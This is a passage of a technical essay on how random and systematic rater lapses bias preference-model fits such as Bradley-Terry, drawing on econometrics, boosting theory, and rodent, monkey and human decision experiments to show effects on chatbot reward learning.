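The rater cares six times as much about safety as about friendliness, but the fitted ratio is 3.3 to 1. Making the dangerous answer worse would hardly change the fitted ratio. Half of all lapses land on the worse answer, so the rater never picks the better one more than 95% of the time, and the fitted gap between the two answers can't exceed $\log 19$, or 2.94.

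In general, a plain fit turns a true gap $d$ into

$$\hat d = \log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)+\varepsilon/2}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-d)+\varepsilon/2}$$

| True gap | Fitted gap, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | Fitted gap, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 4.38 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 2.94 |

Ignoring lapses shrinks small preference gaps only slightly, by a factor of about $1-\varepsilon$, but it shrinks large gaps much more. At a lapse rate of $\varepsilon = 10\%$, a gap of 6 loses half its size and a gap of 10 loses 71%.

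If every gap shrank by the same factor, the analyst would lose only the scale, which can't be recovered from choices anyway. Unequal shrinkage changes the rate at which the rater seems willing to trade one thing for another. Suppose an answer is dangerous but better than its safe rival in four small ways, each worth a gap of 1. Its true value relative to the rival is $4 - 6 = -2$, so an attentive rater would choose it 12% of the time. The fitted values give $4 \times 0.89 - 2.90 = 0.64$, which predicts 65%. A chatbot trained on those values would learn to give the dangerous answer. With a lapse rate of only 2%, the same mistake would require five small improvements. Collecting more comparisons of the original two kinds wouldn't help, because the fit already matches their frequencies exactly.

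### When the order survives

Uniform lapses preserve the order of two options that people compare directly and often. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the better option still wins more than half the time, and a larger true gap gives a larger fitted one. Uniform lapses also preserve the order in a Bradley-Terry ranking of many options if every pair is compared equally often. The fitted ranking then matches the ranking by total wins, which uniform lapses don't change.

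Real comparisons are rarely so balanced. Suppose raters compare A only with C, and prefer A by a gap of 6. They compare B only with D, preferring B by 2.5, and also compare D with C, preferring D by 2.5. B is therefore 5 better than C, and A is 1 better than B. At a lapse rate of 10%, a fit that ignores lapses estimates the gap of 6 as 2.90 and each gap of 2.5 as 2.01. This puts B 4.02 above C, and so ahead of A. The ranking reverses because ignoring lapses shrinks a single large gap more than a chain of moderate ones. The fit still reproduces all three observed frequencies perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the error from the data.

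Lapses also make small samples less reliable, though more data helps with this problem. If raters compare the safe and dangerous answers three times and the majority decides, the dangerous answer wins about once in 55,000 times without lapses. With a 10% lapse rate, it wins once in 127.

Lapses that favour one side can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a company always shows its new model's answer on the left, and raters prefer it by a gap of 0.4, so they pick it 60% of the time when they are paying attention. On 20% of trials, they click the right-hand answer without reading. The old model then wins $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 52\%$ of the recorded choices, and a larger sample makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that its new model is worse. Swapping the sides at random removes this reversal, but ignoring the lapses still makes large gaps look smaller than they are.

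### Misclassified answers in binary choice models

Econometricians study the same problem in surveys, where an interviewer may tick "yes" for someone who said "no". Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, allow the two kinds of error to have different rates. Let $\alpha_0$ be the chance that a true "no" enters the data as a "yes", and $\alpha_1$ the chance of the reverse. If $x$ describes the question and $b$ holds the weights to be estimated,

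$$P(\text{recorded yes}) = \alpha_0 + (1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1)\,F(xb)$$

This is the curve that perception researchers use for lapses that favour one side, in different symbols, and $\alpha_0+\alpha_1$ is the total lapse rate.

The compression arises because, in the formula, a change in $x$ moves the recorded probability by only $1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1$ times as much as it moves the true one. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* describes this scaling as the central result of Hausman and colleagues for errors unrelated to the features of the question. At a lapse rate of 10%, every effect on the probability shrinks by 10%. Lapses distort the values unevenly because a logit fit converts probabilities into log-odds, and near 0 or 1 a small difference in probability is a large difference in log-odds. Wichmann and Hill's flattened perception curves have the same cause.

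Logit and probit estimates are therefore inconsistent, meaning that they don't converge on the true values as the sample grows. Hausman and colleagues correct for the misclassification with a modified maximum likelihood estimator. The error rates can be estimated from the same answers as the weights only under certain conditions, one of which is that the error rates sum to less than one ($\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 < 1$). Error rates of 5% with weights $b$ give exactly the same probabilities as error rates of 95% with weights $-b$, so without this condition the analyst couldn't tell a fairly careful rater from one with opposite tastes who nearly always presses the wrong button. Uniform lapses meet the condition unless the rater lapses on every answer.

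The analyst also has to know the shape of $F$, and the data have to cover enough of the curve to show that shape. Over a narrow range of close calls, $F$ is nearly a straight line, so the answers determine only the product of $1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1$ and $b$. That is why the previous section's two raters looked the same on close calls.

Correcting for lapses with the wrong rate is also risky. Suppose the true lapse rate is 10% and the true gap is 6. An analyst who assumes 8% estimates the gap as 4.3, which is closer than the 2.9 they would get by ignoring lapses. If they assume 11%, the rater picks the better answer more often than the model allows at any gap, so the estimate is infinite.

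The simple shrinkage in Hausman and colleagues' analysis requires errors to be unrelated to the question. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* extends the analysis to errors that depend on the respondent's or question's characteristics. An earlier version of the paper applied the bias formulas to surveys about food stamps and used administrative records to check who had received them. Preference data have no such records, so the size of the bias is harder to establish.

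### Price lists and the cautious-looking rater

Experiments on risk provide a well-studied case of lapses distorting a measured preference. Several studies had found that people who score lower on cognitive tests are more risk-averse. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) argue that these people may just be making more random choices.

Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list, a table in which each row offers a safer and a riskier gamble. The riskier gamble becomes more attractive further down the table, so a consistent person starts with the safer one and switches at some point. People who make more safe choices appear more risk-averse.

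In Andersson and colleagues' first list, a coin toss decided every gamble. The safer one always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The riskier one paid 5 or 60 crowns in the first row, rising to 5 or 220 in the tenth. Someone who cares only about the average payout should choose the safer gamble twice and then switch. If that person lapses with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected number of safe choices is

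$$2\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) + 8\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = 2 + 3\varepsilon$$

If someone should make two safe choices out of ten, a lapse can add a safe choice in eight rows and remove one in only two, so lapses tend to make this person look more cautious than they are. More generally, someone who should make $s$ safe choices out of ten, but picks at random between the two options with probability $\varepsilon$ in each row, makes $s + (5-s)\varepsilon$ on average. Lapses therefore pull the average towards five, which makes a person who should make seven safe choices look bolder than they are.

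The second list had different payoffs, and a person who cared only about the average payout would switch in the middle, after five safe choices. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, so they should switch later, and lapses should make them look less risk-averse. If low scorers lapse more, they should appear more risk-averse than high scorers on the first list and less risk-averse on the second.

A random sample of Danish adults answered online for real money, with 2,334 completing the first experiment in 2008 and 1,396 of them completing the second a year later. They also took a test of 20 visual pattern puzzles. After dropping everyone who chose the same side in all ten rows, Andersson and colleagues found that test scores and the number of safe choices had a correlation of −0.073 on the first list and +0.114 on the second, according to the working-paper version. Among the 905 remaining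 people who did both experiments, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084.

These correlations are small, but they have opposite signs for the same people, which a stable link between intelligence and caution can't explain. Lapses can explain it, but so can ordinary noise in comparing gambles or a habit of switching halfway down any list, since both also pull the count of safe choices towards the middle. Andersson and colleagues discuss the switching habit and acknowledge that earlier experiments with price lists fit it too.

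### Correcting for carelessness

In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) fitted a model with varying risk aversion and a tremble to the same participants' choices. They first assumed that everyone's choices were equally noisy. Using the first list alone, the estimated coefficient of risk aversion was 0.0148 lower for each extra puzzle solved. Combining the two lists reduced this difference to 0.0088, so balancing the questions removed only part of the apparent link between puzzle solving and risk aversion.

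When they also let the noise and the tremble depend on test score, age, education and personality, the figure fell to 0.0065 and was no longer statistically significant. Higher scorers trembled significantly less. When the same correction was applied to the first list alone, a clear link of 0.0130 remained, so the statistical model needed both lists.

The drop from 0.0088 to 0.0065 is small compared with the standard errors, which are both above 0.004. The first estimate was only just significant at the 10% level. The data are therefore consistent with either no link or a weak one between cognitive ability and risk aversion. The opposite correlations on the two lists are much stronger evidence that the choice of questions can create a link.

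The estimated tremble is also suspiciously large. When noise was assumed to be equal for everyone, the combined lists gave an error floor of 25.6%, which corresponds to a lapse rate of 51%. It is hard to believe that people ignored the gambles half the time. The model allowed for differences in taste only through a few personal characteristics, so it probably counted many steady but unusual preferences as trembles.

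Bruner (2017) proposed the reverse explanation, that risk aversion makes people make fewer errors. Bruner first estimated each person's risk aversion and then related it to how often they chose dominated options. Andersson and colleagues reply that errors had already biased the estimates of risk aversion, since in Bruner's task a risk-averse person who errs more looks even more risk-averse. They also cite Vieider (2018), which made a similar correction to a study in Afghanistan that had linked exposure to violence with a preference for certainty. Vieider found that differences in how randomly people chose could account for the link.

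In preference data generally, a difference in carelessness between groups can look like a difference in values. If one group of raters lapses more than another, fitting a model that ignores lapses will make that group appear to care less about everything, especially the things it cares about most.

### When slips change which feature matters

A chatbot rater seldom sees the same pair of responses often enough for an analyst to estimate separately how much the rater prefers one to the other. The analyst has to explain many pairs with a few shared features, such as accuracy and tone. Lapses can then make the fitted model wrong even about pairs in the data used to fit it.

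The best-known result of this kind is about boosting, which combines many simple rules into one classifier by weighted vote. Most boosting methods choose the weights by minimising a convex loss. Under a convex loss, an example's pull on the fit never weakens as the example contradicts the fit more strongly, so the loss can't be redescending. The negative log-likelihood of Boltzmann noise is also convex.

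Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that boosting can fail when labels are randomly flipped. For every loss in a broad convex family, and every flip rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset of four examples, two of them identical, for which the weights that minimise the loss misclassify two of the four. A simple weighted vote classifies all four correctly, and boosting easily finds such a vote if the labels are clean.

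Their dataset translates easily into preferences. Suppose a rater cares only about factual errors, each worth a gap of 10, and lapses 10% of the time. The analyst fits one weight for errors and another for friendliness. The better answer differs from its rival in one of three ways:

| The better answer has | Share of pairs | Rater picks it | Plain fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fewer errors, same friendliness | 25% | 95% | 97% |
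| 1 fewer error, 5 points friendlier | 25% | 95% | 76% |
| 1 fewer error, 1 point less friendly | 50% | 95% | 47% |

The fit gives each error a weight of 0.07 and each point of friendliness a weight of 0.21, although the rater doesn't care about friendliness. On half the pairs, it predicts that the rater will slightly prefer the worse answer.

At the true weight on errors, two answers that differ by 50 errors are separated by a gap of 500, so a Boltzmann model gives a slip on such a pair almost no probability. When slips do occur on these pairs, the fit cuts the weight on errors drastically. A difference of one error then has almost no effect on the predicted choice, which leaves only friendliness to account for the rater's choices on the other pairs. The better answer is friendlier by five points in a quarter of the pairs and less friendly by one point in half of them, so the fit gives friendliness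 a positive weight. A model with a lapse rate of 10% would match all three choice frequencies with a large weight on errors and none on friendliness.

Long and Servedio also tried a version with 21 yes-or-no features. They generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples and flipped 10% of the labels. A majority vote of the features would have correctly classified every example whose label was not flipped, but LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, had an average training error of 30%.

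The theorem applies directly to logistic fits because, with two features, the idealised form of LogitBoost is a logistic regression without a constant term. The theorem shows that bad datasets exist, but not that they are common. In the example above, the prediction reverses only if the first kind of pair differs by about 25 errors or more. Some features do vary that widely. For example, one chatbot answer can easily be hundreds of words longer than another.

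The result also depends on the model being too simple to fit the data. Long and Servedio explain that their construction forces a choice between many low-loss errors and a few high-loss ones. A model that could give each pair its own gap would avoid this choice by setting all three gaps to 2.94, which orders every pair correctly. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, go further and attribute the failure entirely to linear models, not to the loss or the algorithm. This is only partly reassuring for preferences, because a flexible model may recover the order of the answers in each pair but still learns compressed gaps with a plain logistic loss.

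A large neural network is far more flexible than a sum of two features, so it should be less prone to this kind of reversal. But it still has to generalize across pairs, because most pairs have only one or a few labels.

### Near-certain preferences

Even a very low lapse rate can matter when the analyst predicts one comparison from others. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how an error in one fitted probability affects the rest. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A over C and $q$ is the probability of choosing C over B, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds for $p$ and $q$ to get the odds of choosing A over B. When $p$ is close to 1, a tiny change in it changes the odds a great deal. In the paper's example, $q$ is 0.02 and $p$ is 0.99 in the data, but one training run gives 0.9999 for $p$ and another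 gives 0.9801. The predicted probability of choosing A over B is then 99.5% in the first run (the paper reports 96%, which doesn't match its formula) and 50% in the second. Around $p = 0.99$, a small change in $p$ changes the prediction by more than 20 times as much.

Lapses cause errors of this size. Suppose the true values of $p$ and $q$ are 0.9999 and 0.02, and the rater lapses 2% of the time. The recorded frequencies are 0.990 and 0.030, each within one percentage point of the true value. A model fitted to these frequencies without accounting for lapses predicts that the rater will choose A over B 75% of the time, but the true probability is 99.5%.

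Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any model based on differences in value has this sensitivity if its probabilities run smoothly from 0 to 1 and treat the two options symmetrically. The result covers models with heavy-tailed errors as well as those with Boltzmann noise. Adding a lapse rate corrects the average error but doesn't remove the sensitivity, because a recorded frequency close to the maximum the lapse rate allows is compatible with a wide range of differences in value. Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between representing very strong preferences and making stable predictions. They also show that the sensitive region is smaller when people rank three or more options at once.

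Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether chatbots' indirect preferences, those between options never compared in training, can be unstable. They used DPO to train copies of Llama 3 8B on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and the first and third were never compared. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied between datasets from 0 to 100%. A fairly small change in this share sometimes moved the models from almost never preferring one of the two uncompared animals to almost always preferring it. Not all of these swings occurred where the theory predicted, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that existing biases in the model or difficulties in training caused the mismatch. The experiment confirms that indirect preferences can be unstable, but it is weak evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula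 is the reason.

### Can a lower β absorb the problem?

Lowering the rationality parameter β to treat lapses as extra noise can't correct the inferred preferences if the analyst estimates the values freely. Halving β doubles all the fitted values, so the gaps of 2.90 and 0.89 become 5.80 and 1.77, and the ratio is still 3.3 to 1.

Some methods fix the scale of the values so that they can estimate the noise separately. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, do this for choices between gambles by setting the value of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. They also require that more money is always better, that each extra pound adds no more value than the last, and that value never rises too steeply. They attribute response errors to causes such as limited attention and changes of mood, and represent all these errors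 with a single noise term that leads to the Boltzmann formula.

Such constraints rule out absurd results, but they don't undo the compression. Suppose someone prefers £10 to nothing by a gap of 6 and £20 to £10 by a gap of 1. On a scale where nothing is worth 0 and £20 is worth 1, £10 is worth $6/7$, or 0.86. With a lapse rate of 10%, a fit to these two comparisons that ignores lapses gives $2.90/3.78$, or 0.77, which also satisfies all the constraints. The estimated β falls from 7 to 3.8 and absorbs the overall shrinkage, but the relative value of £10 is still wrong. The analyst would expect this person to give up a sure £10 for an 80% chance of £20, but the person would want at least an 86% chance.

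A lower β does help when the analyst has a fixed list of hypotheses about the rater's values. With β at 0.46, the analyst who was 1,000 to 1 sure of the truth is still 10 to 1 sure after one slip at a gap of 10. A lapse rate of 2% gives the same protection and lets the analyst learn much more from correct choices. A correct choice at a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 6.9 under the lapse rate, but by only 2.5 under the lower β.

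Regularisation, which penalises large weights or stops the fitting early, helps when data are scarce because it keeps a few slips from dominating the estimates. It doesn't correct the bias that remains in a large sample, and it can make the compression worse because it shrinks the fitted values. Long and Servedio proved that convex boosting still fails on their counterexamples if it stops after a set number of steps or if a limit on the total weight is fixed in advance. In one counterexample, the first step already reaches the wrong answer. They left open whether a limit chosen after seeing the data might work, but doubted it.

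Ignoring lapses does little harm when all the gaps are small. At a lapse rate of 10%, a gap of 0.5 shrinks by 10% and a gap of 1 by 11%, so a lower β describes both almost perfectly. Most Arena votes are probably in this range. Ignoring lapses also does little harm when the gaps are all about the same size, or when the analyst only needs to know which of two options people prefer and has compared them directly many times. But a lower β can't describe a mixture of trivial and very important differences, which a chatbot's training data contain if they cover both tone and safety.

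## Are lapses really random and independent of the stakes?

A constant lapse rate assumes that the chance of a lapse does not depend on the options' values, so a rater is as likely to misclick when the worse answer is dangerous as when it is dull. It also assumes that each lapse is independent of the previous one and that lapses are spread evenly across the options. The lapse of the rater who clicked the dangerous rice answer out of habit violates the last two assumptions, because it depended on earlier trials and the habit could only produce clicks on one side.

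Much of the detailed evidence comes from rats, mice and monkeys, which will make tens of thousands of choices for small rewards and lapse often enough for researchers to study the lapses.

### Rats that lapse less for a larger reward

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or got both at once for one second. They then poked their nose into a port on the right or left to report whether the rate was above or below 12.5 per second. A correct answer earned 24 microlitres of water. Over 347,537 trials, 17 rats had an average total lapse rate of 21% with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both.

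If lapses were errors in movement, they should have been equally common in all three conditions, since the movement was the same. Assuming the same lapse rate in every condition also made the rats seem to combine sight and sound better than a perfect observer could. When the analysis let the rate differ between conditions, their performance matched the theoretical best.

Inattention is a more plausible cause, because two signals are harder to miss than one, but an experiment with five rats counted against it. The researchers included some "neutral" trials, in which the clicks varied as usual but the light always flashed 12 times a second, a rate so close to the boundary that the flashes were almost no help. Neutral trials were just as noticeable as ordinary combined trials, and a rat could not tell them apart without paying attention. Inattention should therefore have caused equally many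 lapses on both, but the rats lapsed more on the neutral trials.

The study explains the lapses as exploration. A rat that isn't completely sure which port gives a reward will occasionally try the one it thinks is worse, in case it is wrong. It should do this more often when the signals are ambiguous, because it learns less about the rule from a reward that follows an ambiguous signal.

Changing the reward for only one answer helps distinguish further between the explanations. The researchers raised the water reward for correct "high" answers to 36 microlitres for three rats and cut it to 16 for three others, leaving the reward for "low" answers unchanged.

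| Cause of lapses | Neutral trials, compared with ordinary combined trials | More water for correct "high" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motor errors | Same lapse rate | No change |
| Inattention | Same lapse rate | Fewer errors on high rates, more on low rates |
| Exploration | More lapses | Fewer errors on high rates only |

The rats behaved as exploration predicts. When "high" answers earned more water, they made fewer errors on the fastest sequences, and when those answers earned less, they made more. Their errors on the slowest sequences didn't change in either case. An inattentive rat would have to guess, and should guess "high" more often when "high" earns more, which would cause extra errors on slow sequences. Rewarding rats half the time for wrong answers on high-rate trials also increased errors on those trials alone.

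On a few trials, a light marked the port with the water, so there was no uncertainty. The rats went to the wrong port 0.3% of the time when the water was on the left and 1.1% when it was on the right, and changing the rewards made no difference. Slips in carrying out a choice therefore explain only a small part of the 6% to 21%. However, the groups in the reward experiments were small, so a small change on the other side could have gone unnoticed.

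### Why a bounded reward leaves a floor of errors

Boltzmann noise can produce this pattern without any lapses. Let $p$ be the rat's confidence that the rate is high, and $r$ the amount of water for a correct answer. The right-hand port is then worth $pr$ on average and the left-hand port $(1-p)r$, so the value gap is

$$d = \beta r\,(2p-1)$$

As the clicks get faster, $p$ approaches 1 and the gap approaches $\beta r$. Even on the easiest trials, the rat errs with probability $\sigma(-\beta r)$. A researcher who plots errors against the click rate sees them level off there and may call that level a lapse rate, but unlike a true lapse rate, it drops when the reward rises.

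A total lapse rate of 21% means an average error rate of 10.5% on the easiest trials, which corresponds to a $\beta r$ of 2.1. If β stayed the same, 50% more water would raise $\beta r$ to 3.2 and cut the error rate to 3.9%. The 6% lapse rate on combined trials requires a $\beta r$ of 3.5. The water is the same on those trials, so β must be about 1.6 times as high. The exploration model allows for this by making β rise as the rat becomes more certain about what each port yields. That makes the model more flexible than one with a single β, so its good fit is a little less impressive.

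Exploratory errors of this kind are apparent lapses: they look independent of the evidence in averaged data, but they have a systematic cause.

Something similar could happen with paid raters. A rater on a flat fee loses nothing by picking an answer that recommends leaving cooked rice on the counter for three days. If raters are only careful when they personally stand to gain, their error rate could stop falling no matter how much worse the dangerous answer gets, even if they never misclick or stop paying attention.

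### Monkeys that learn more when they lapse more

Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues (2019), in *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, looked for exploration with a different task. Two macaques chose between three pictures that differed in colour and shape. Choosing the picture with a particular colour or shape earned a reward, and after 15 correct choices the rule changed without warning. Errors in the last ten trials before a change counted as lapses, because by then the monkeys knew the rule.

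The monkeys learned more in sessions with more lapses, whereas they should have learned less if boredom or fatigue caused them. Across 89 sessions, the lapse rate had a correlation of 0.49 with how strongly each outcome influenced the next choice. In sessions with more lapses, the monkeys also gave up outdated rules faster, although this second correlation was weak and not significant in the monkey with fewer sessions. After regular access to cocaine, the monkeys lapsed less and took longer to give up old rules, which again suggests that lapses and flexibility share a cause.

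The lapses were also unevenly spread. A monkey could switch to a picture that differed from its last choice in both colour and shape, or in only one of them. Changing one feature is more informative, since it shows which feature had earned the reward. Lapses that changed only one feature were 1.7 times as common as they would have been if the monkeys had picked at random.

### Lapses that come in runs

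The rat and monkey experiments mostly concern why animals lapse. The timing of lapses matters just as much for a statistical model, because a constant lapse rate assumes that a lapse is equally likely on every trial, regardless of what happened on earlier trials.

In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) replaced the independent coin flip on each trial with a hidden Markov model, in which the animal is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own choice curve. After every trial the animal stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The ordinary lapse model is a special case with two states, "engaged" and "lapse", in which the next state doesn't depend on the current one.

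The data came from 37 mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right of a screen. A model with three states predicted new choices better than the lapse model for every mouse. In one state, the mice relied heavily on the pattern. In the other two, most of them favoured the left or the right and relied less on the pattern. One mouse was correct on 90% of trials in the first state, but only 60% and 58% in its two biased states.

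If lapses were independent, a mouse with a 20% lapse rate would stay in the lapse state for 1.25 trials on average. The typical mouse stayed in a biased state for 12 or 13 trials and in the engaged state for 24. So a mouse that seems mildly careless all the time may alternate between long careful periods and shorter careless ones. The averaged choice curve can't show this, because a model with long-lasting states can produce exactly the same curve as independent lapses.

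Ashwood and colleagues also analysed 27 people who judged which of two patterns of moving dots moved more coherently. For 24 of them, a model with two or three states did better than the lapse model, and the median session had six switches between states. But the improvement was small for any one choice, at only 0.013 bits per trial, about half the average in a second group of mice. Over a long session of 500 new trials, that would make the data 90 times as probable under the two-state model as under the lapse model.

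The human states were also different, in that people used the dots in both states but leaned towards "more" in one and "less" in the other. This bias mainly affects close calls, so the human data show that people's biases drift, but are much weaker evidence that people stop paying attention for a dozen trials at a time.

What starts a spell is less clear. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* found that past choices, rewards and the side of the stimulus helped predict when mice would switch. The length of a spell can also be hard to estimate. Rmus, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, simulated learners who sometimes stopped paying attention. Estimates of how long the inattention lasted correlated with the true values at 0.5 for a standard method and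 0.81 for a neural network trained on simulated data.

### How a habit can look like a lapse

Animals also tend to repeat choices that have just been rewarded. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows how this habit can create a minimum error rate in averaged data, even if the animal weighs the evidence on every trial.

The explanation uses a common model of decisions, in which evidence pushes a running total up or down until it reaches one of two boundaries. The first boundary it reaches determines the choice. Without a habit, the total starts halfway between them. After a rewarded choice on the right, it starts closer to the right-hand boundary. Let $s$ be the starting point, from $-1$ at the wrong boundary to $1$ at the correct one, and let $d$ be the gap that the evidence would produce from the middle. The probability of a correct choice is

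$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1-e^{-d(1+s)}}{1-e^{-2d}}$$

At $s=0$ this is $\sigma(d)$, the Boltzmann formula. When $s$ is close to $-1$, the total can hit the wrong boundary before the evidence has had time to move it, so the choice is often wrong even when the evidence is strong.

Suppose a rater starts in the middle on 80% of trials, 80% of the way to the left on 10%, and 80% of the way to the right on the other 10%. The table gives the error rates.

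| Gap from the middle | No lean | Lean towards the wrong answer | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 66.4% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 36.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 1.8% | 0.18% |

An analyst whose easiest pairs have a gap of 10 would see an error rate of 1.4% and might infer a lapse rate of nearly 3%. The analyst would need pairs at a gap of 20 to see that the errors are still falling. If the starting points were spread evenly over the whole range between the boundaries, the average error rate at large gaps would be about $1/(2d)$, which falls as fast as it does under Cauchy errors. So a heavy tail in someone's choices could come from a habit that changes from trial to trial.

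The study tested this on 152 rats that heard clicks from both sides and had to choose the side with more clicks. The error rate on the easiest trials depended on which side had just been rewarded. On average, trial history affected 17% of a rat's lapses, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between rats. Adding a starting point that depended on past trials improved the model for 147 of the 152 rats, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The model still included a separate rate of true lapses, and most lapses showed no effect of history.

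Response times support the same account. In a second experiment, six rats could answer as soon as they liked, and their errors were faster than their correct choices. The model predicts this because a total that starts near the wrong boundary reaches it sooner. The model also correctly predicts that habit matters most in fast choices.

Habits like these can be useful. In *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals*, Fritsche, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained ten mice on sequences in which the correct side usually repeated or usually alternated. Over several days the mice learned to favor the side that the sequence made more likely, which made them more accurate on the hardest trials. This bias persisted into the next day, when the order was random again. Fritsche and colleagues cite experiments in which people adapt to sequences too. A rater could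 therefore pick up a habit from unhelpfully designed software. If the new model's answer is always on the left and is usually better, it is sensible to favor the left.

### Do people make fewer costly mistakes?

Economists have used coordination games, where each player earns more by matching the choices of others, to test whether errors depend on their cost. They count a choice as a deviation if it differs from the one that would have earned the most had everyone else repeated their last move.

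Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found that 96% of decisions were best replies in this sense. Deviations were rarer when they cost more, as Boltzmann noise predicts and broadly in line with Myerson's assumption that worse mistakes are less likely. Deviations showed little sign of coming in runs, though some people deviated more than others.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a very similar game. They had 240 students play in groups of 20 for 200 rounds. In each round, every player chose between two symbols. Part of each group would earn more if everyone settled on the first symbol, and the rest would earn more if everyone settled on the second. Players deviated from the best reply 7.6% of the time.

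Under Boltzmann noise, people should deviate less when the best reply pays more, and deviate more when the alternative pays more. Lim and Neary found the first effect in the pooled data but not the second, and none of the 12 sessions clearly showed both. The first effect was significant in only one of the three versions of the game. The effects of the two payoffs are hard to separate, because each extra player who picks a symbol makes that symbol pay more and the other one pay less.

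The deviations violated the other two assumptions of a constant lapse rate more clearly. Players who had just deviated did so again 46% to 56% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 3% to 4% for players who had just made the best reply. A few players who deviated constantly could account for some of this difference. Players also deviated more often toward the symbol they preferred. When the first symbol was the best reply, players who preferred it deviated 1% to 7% of the time, while those who preferred the other symbol deviated 18% to 35% of the time.

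In surveys after the game, some of these players explained that they had deviated on purpose, to show the others that they were unhappy with the current outcome. This may account for part of the disagreement with Mäs and Nax. Lim and Neary point out that participants in Mäs and Nax's experiment knew neither the structure of the network nor each other's payoffs. A signal is less useful when players don't know who will see it or what those people want. Lim and Neary also found that deviations declined over the session, as trembles did in the lottery experiment by Loomes and colleagues.

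The stakes were small. Lim and Neary paid for two randomly chosen rounds out of 200, so a deviation that lost 50 Hong Kong dollars in its round had an expected cost of half a Hong Kong dollar, or about six US cents. People might take more care over larger sums.

A person's errors can also depend on value without depending on the gap between the options. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026), 258 people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards whose chances of winning drifted over time. Each winning card paid two cents. Under Boltzmann noise, people would switch most when the two decks were about equally good. Participants instead switched more when both decks were poor and less when both were rich, and the value of the deck they had not chosen hardly mattered. Zid and colleagues conclude that people keep an option until its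 value drops below some threshold and then try another. Lim and Neary's pooled result looks similar, since players deviated less when the best reply paid well, but the alternative's payoff had little effect.

Errors may also depend on the surrounding choices. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinated more often when the games' payoffs came from a narrower range. This fits the idea that people spread limited mental precision over the range they expect, so a difference of one pound may be easier to notice among small sums than among large ones. If so, the noise depends on relative stakes, and β will differ between sets of questions.

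Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, studied repeated choices between the same lotteries. Neither the difficulty of the choice nor mental load explained the inconsistent answers. People were inconsistent when striking features of the lotteries conflicted, such as when one lottery had a higher chance of both the top prize and the worst outcome. This is a reason to doubt that inconsistency is mainly inattention, but it provides little evidence about lapses on questions where one option is better in every way.

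The claim that people lapse less when more is at stake is plausible but poorly supported, because none of these human experiments raised the stakes on a question while keeping it equally easy. Researchers could test the claim directly in a large study by having people choose between obviously unequal options, sometimes for pennies and sometimes for £50, and comparing the error rates.

### From trained animals to people with opinions

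The results on exploration, long disengaged spells and reward-driven habits all come from animals trained to earn rewards. A rat has to learn the rules from what gets rewarded and can never be sure that they won't change, so trying the "wrong" port is a reasonable way to check. People in experiments usually read the instructions first, so they may have less reason to explore.

Rodents also lapse much more than people. According to Ashwood and colleagues, lapses can make up 10–20% of all trials in rodent experiments, whereas attentive adults seem to lapse on a few percent of easy choices. When a light showed the rats where the water was, their total lapse rate was 1.4%, which is closer to the human figure. Rats may slip about as often as people but also make many exploratory choices. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* also notes that large history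 effects are common in rodents but not in humans or other primates.

A person who compares two chatbot answers has even less reason to explore. Both answers are on the screen, no reward follows, and choosing the worse one teaches the rater nothing. Exploration better explains the choices of someone who uses a product, such as a listener who plays an unfamiliar song or a chatbot user who tries a new writing style. They find out what they like by choosing, as the card players did.

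Habits and spells of inattention probably carry over better, because neither requires a reward. Raters answer long runs of similar questions, get tired and use the same two buttons throughout. But the evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from tasks that differ from stating preferences. The human data that Ashwood and colleagues analysed came from judgements about moving dots, which have correct answers, and the coordination players were trying to influence one another.

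### What a constant rate gets wrong

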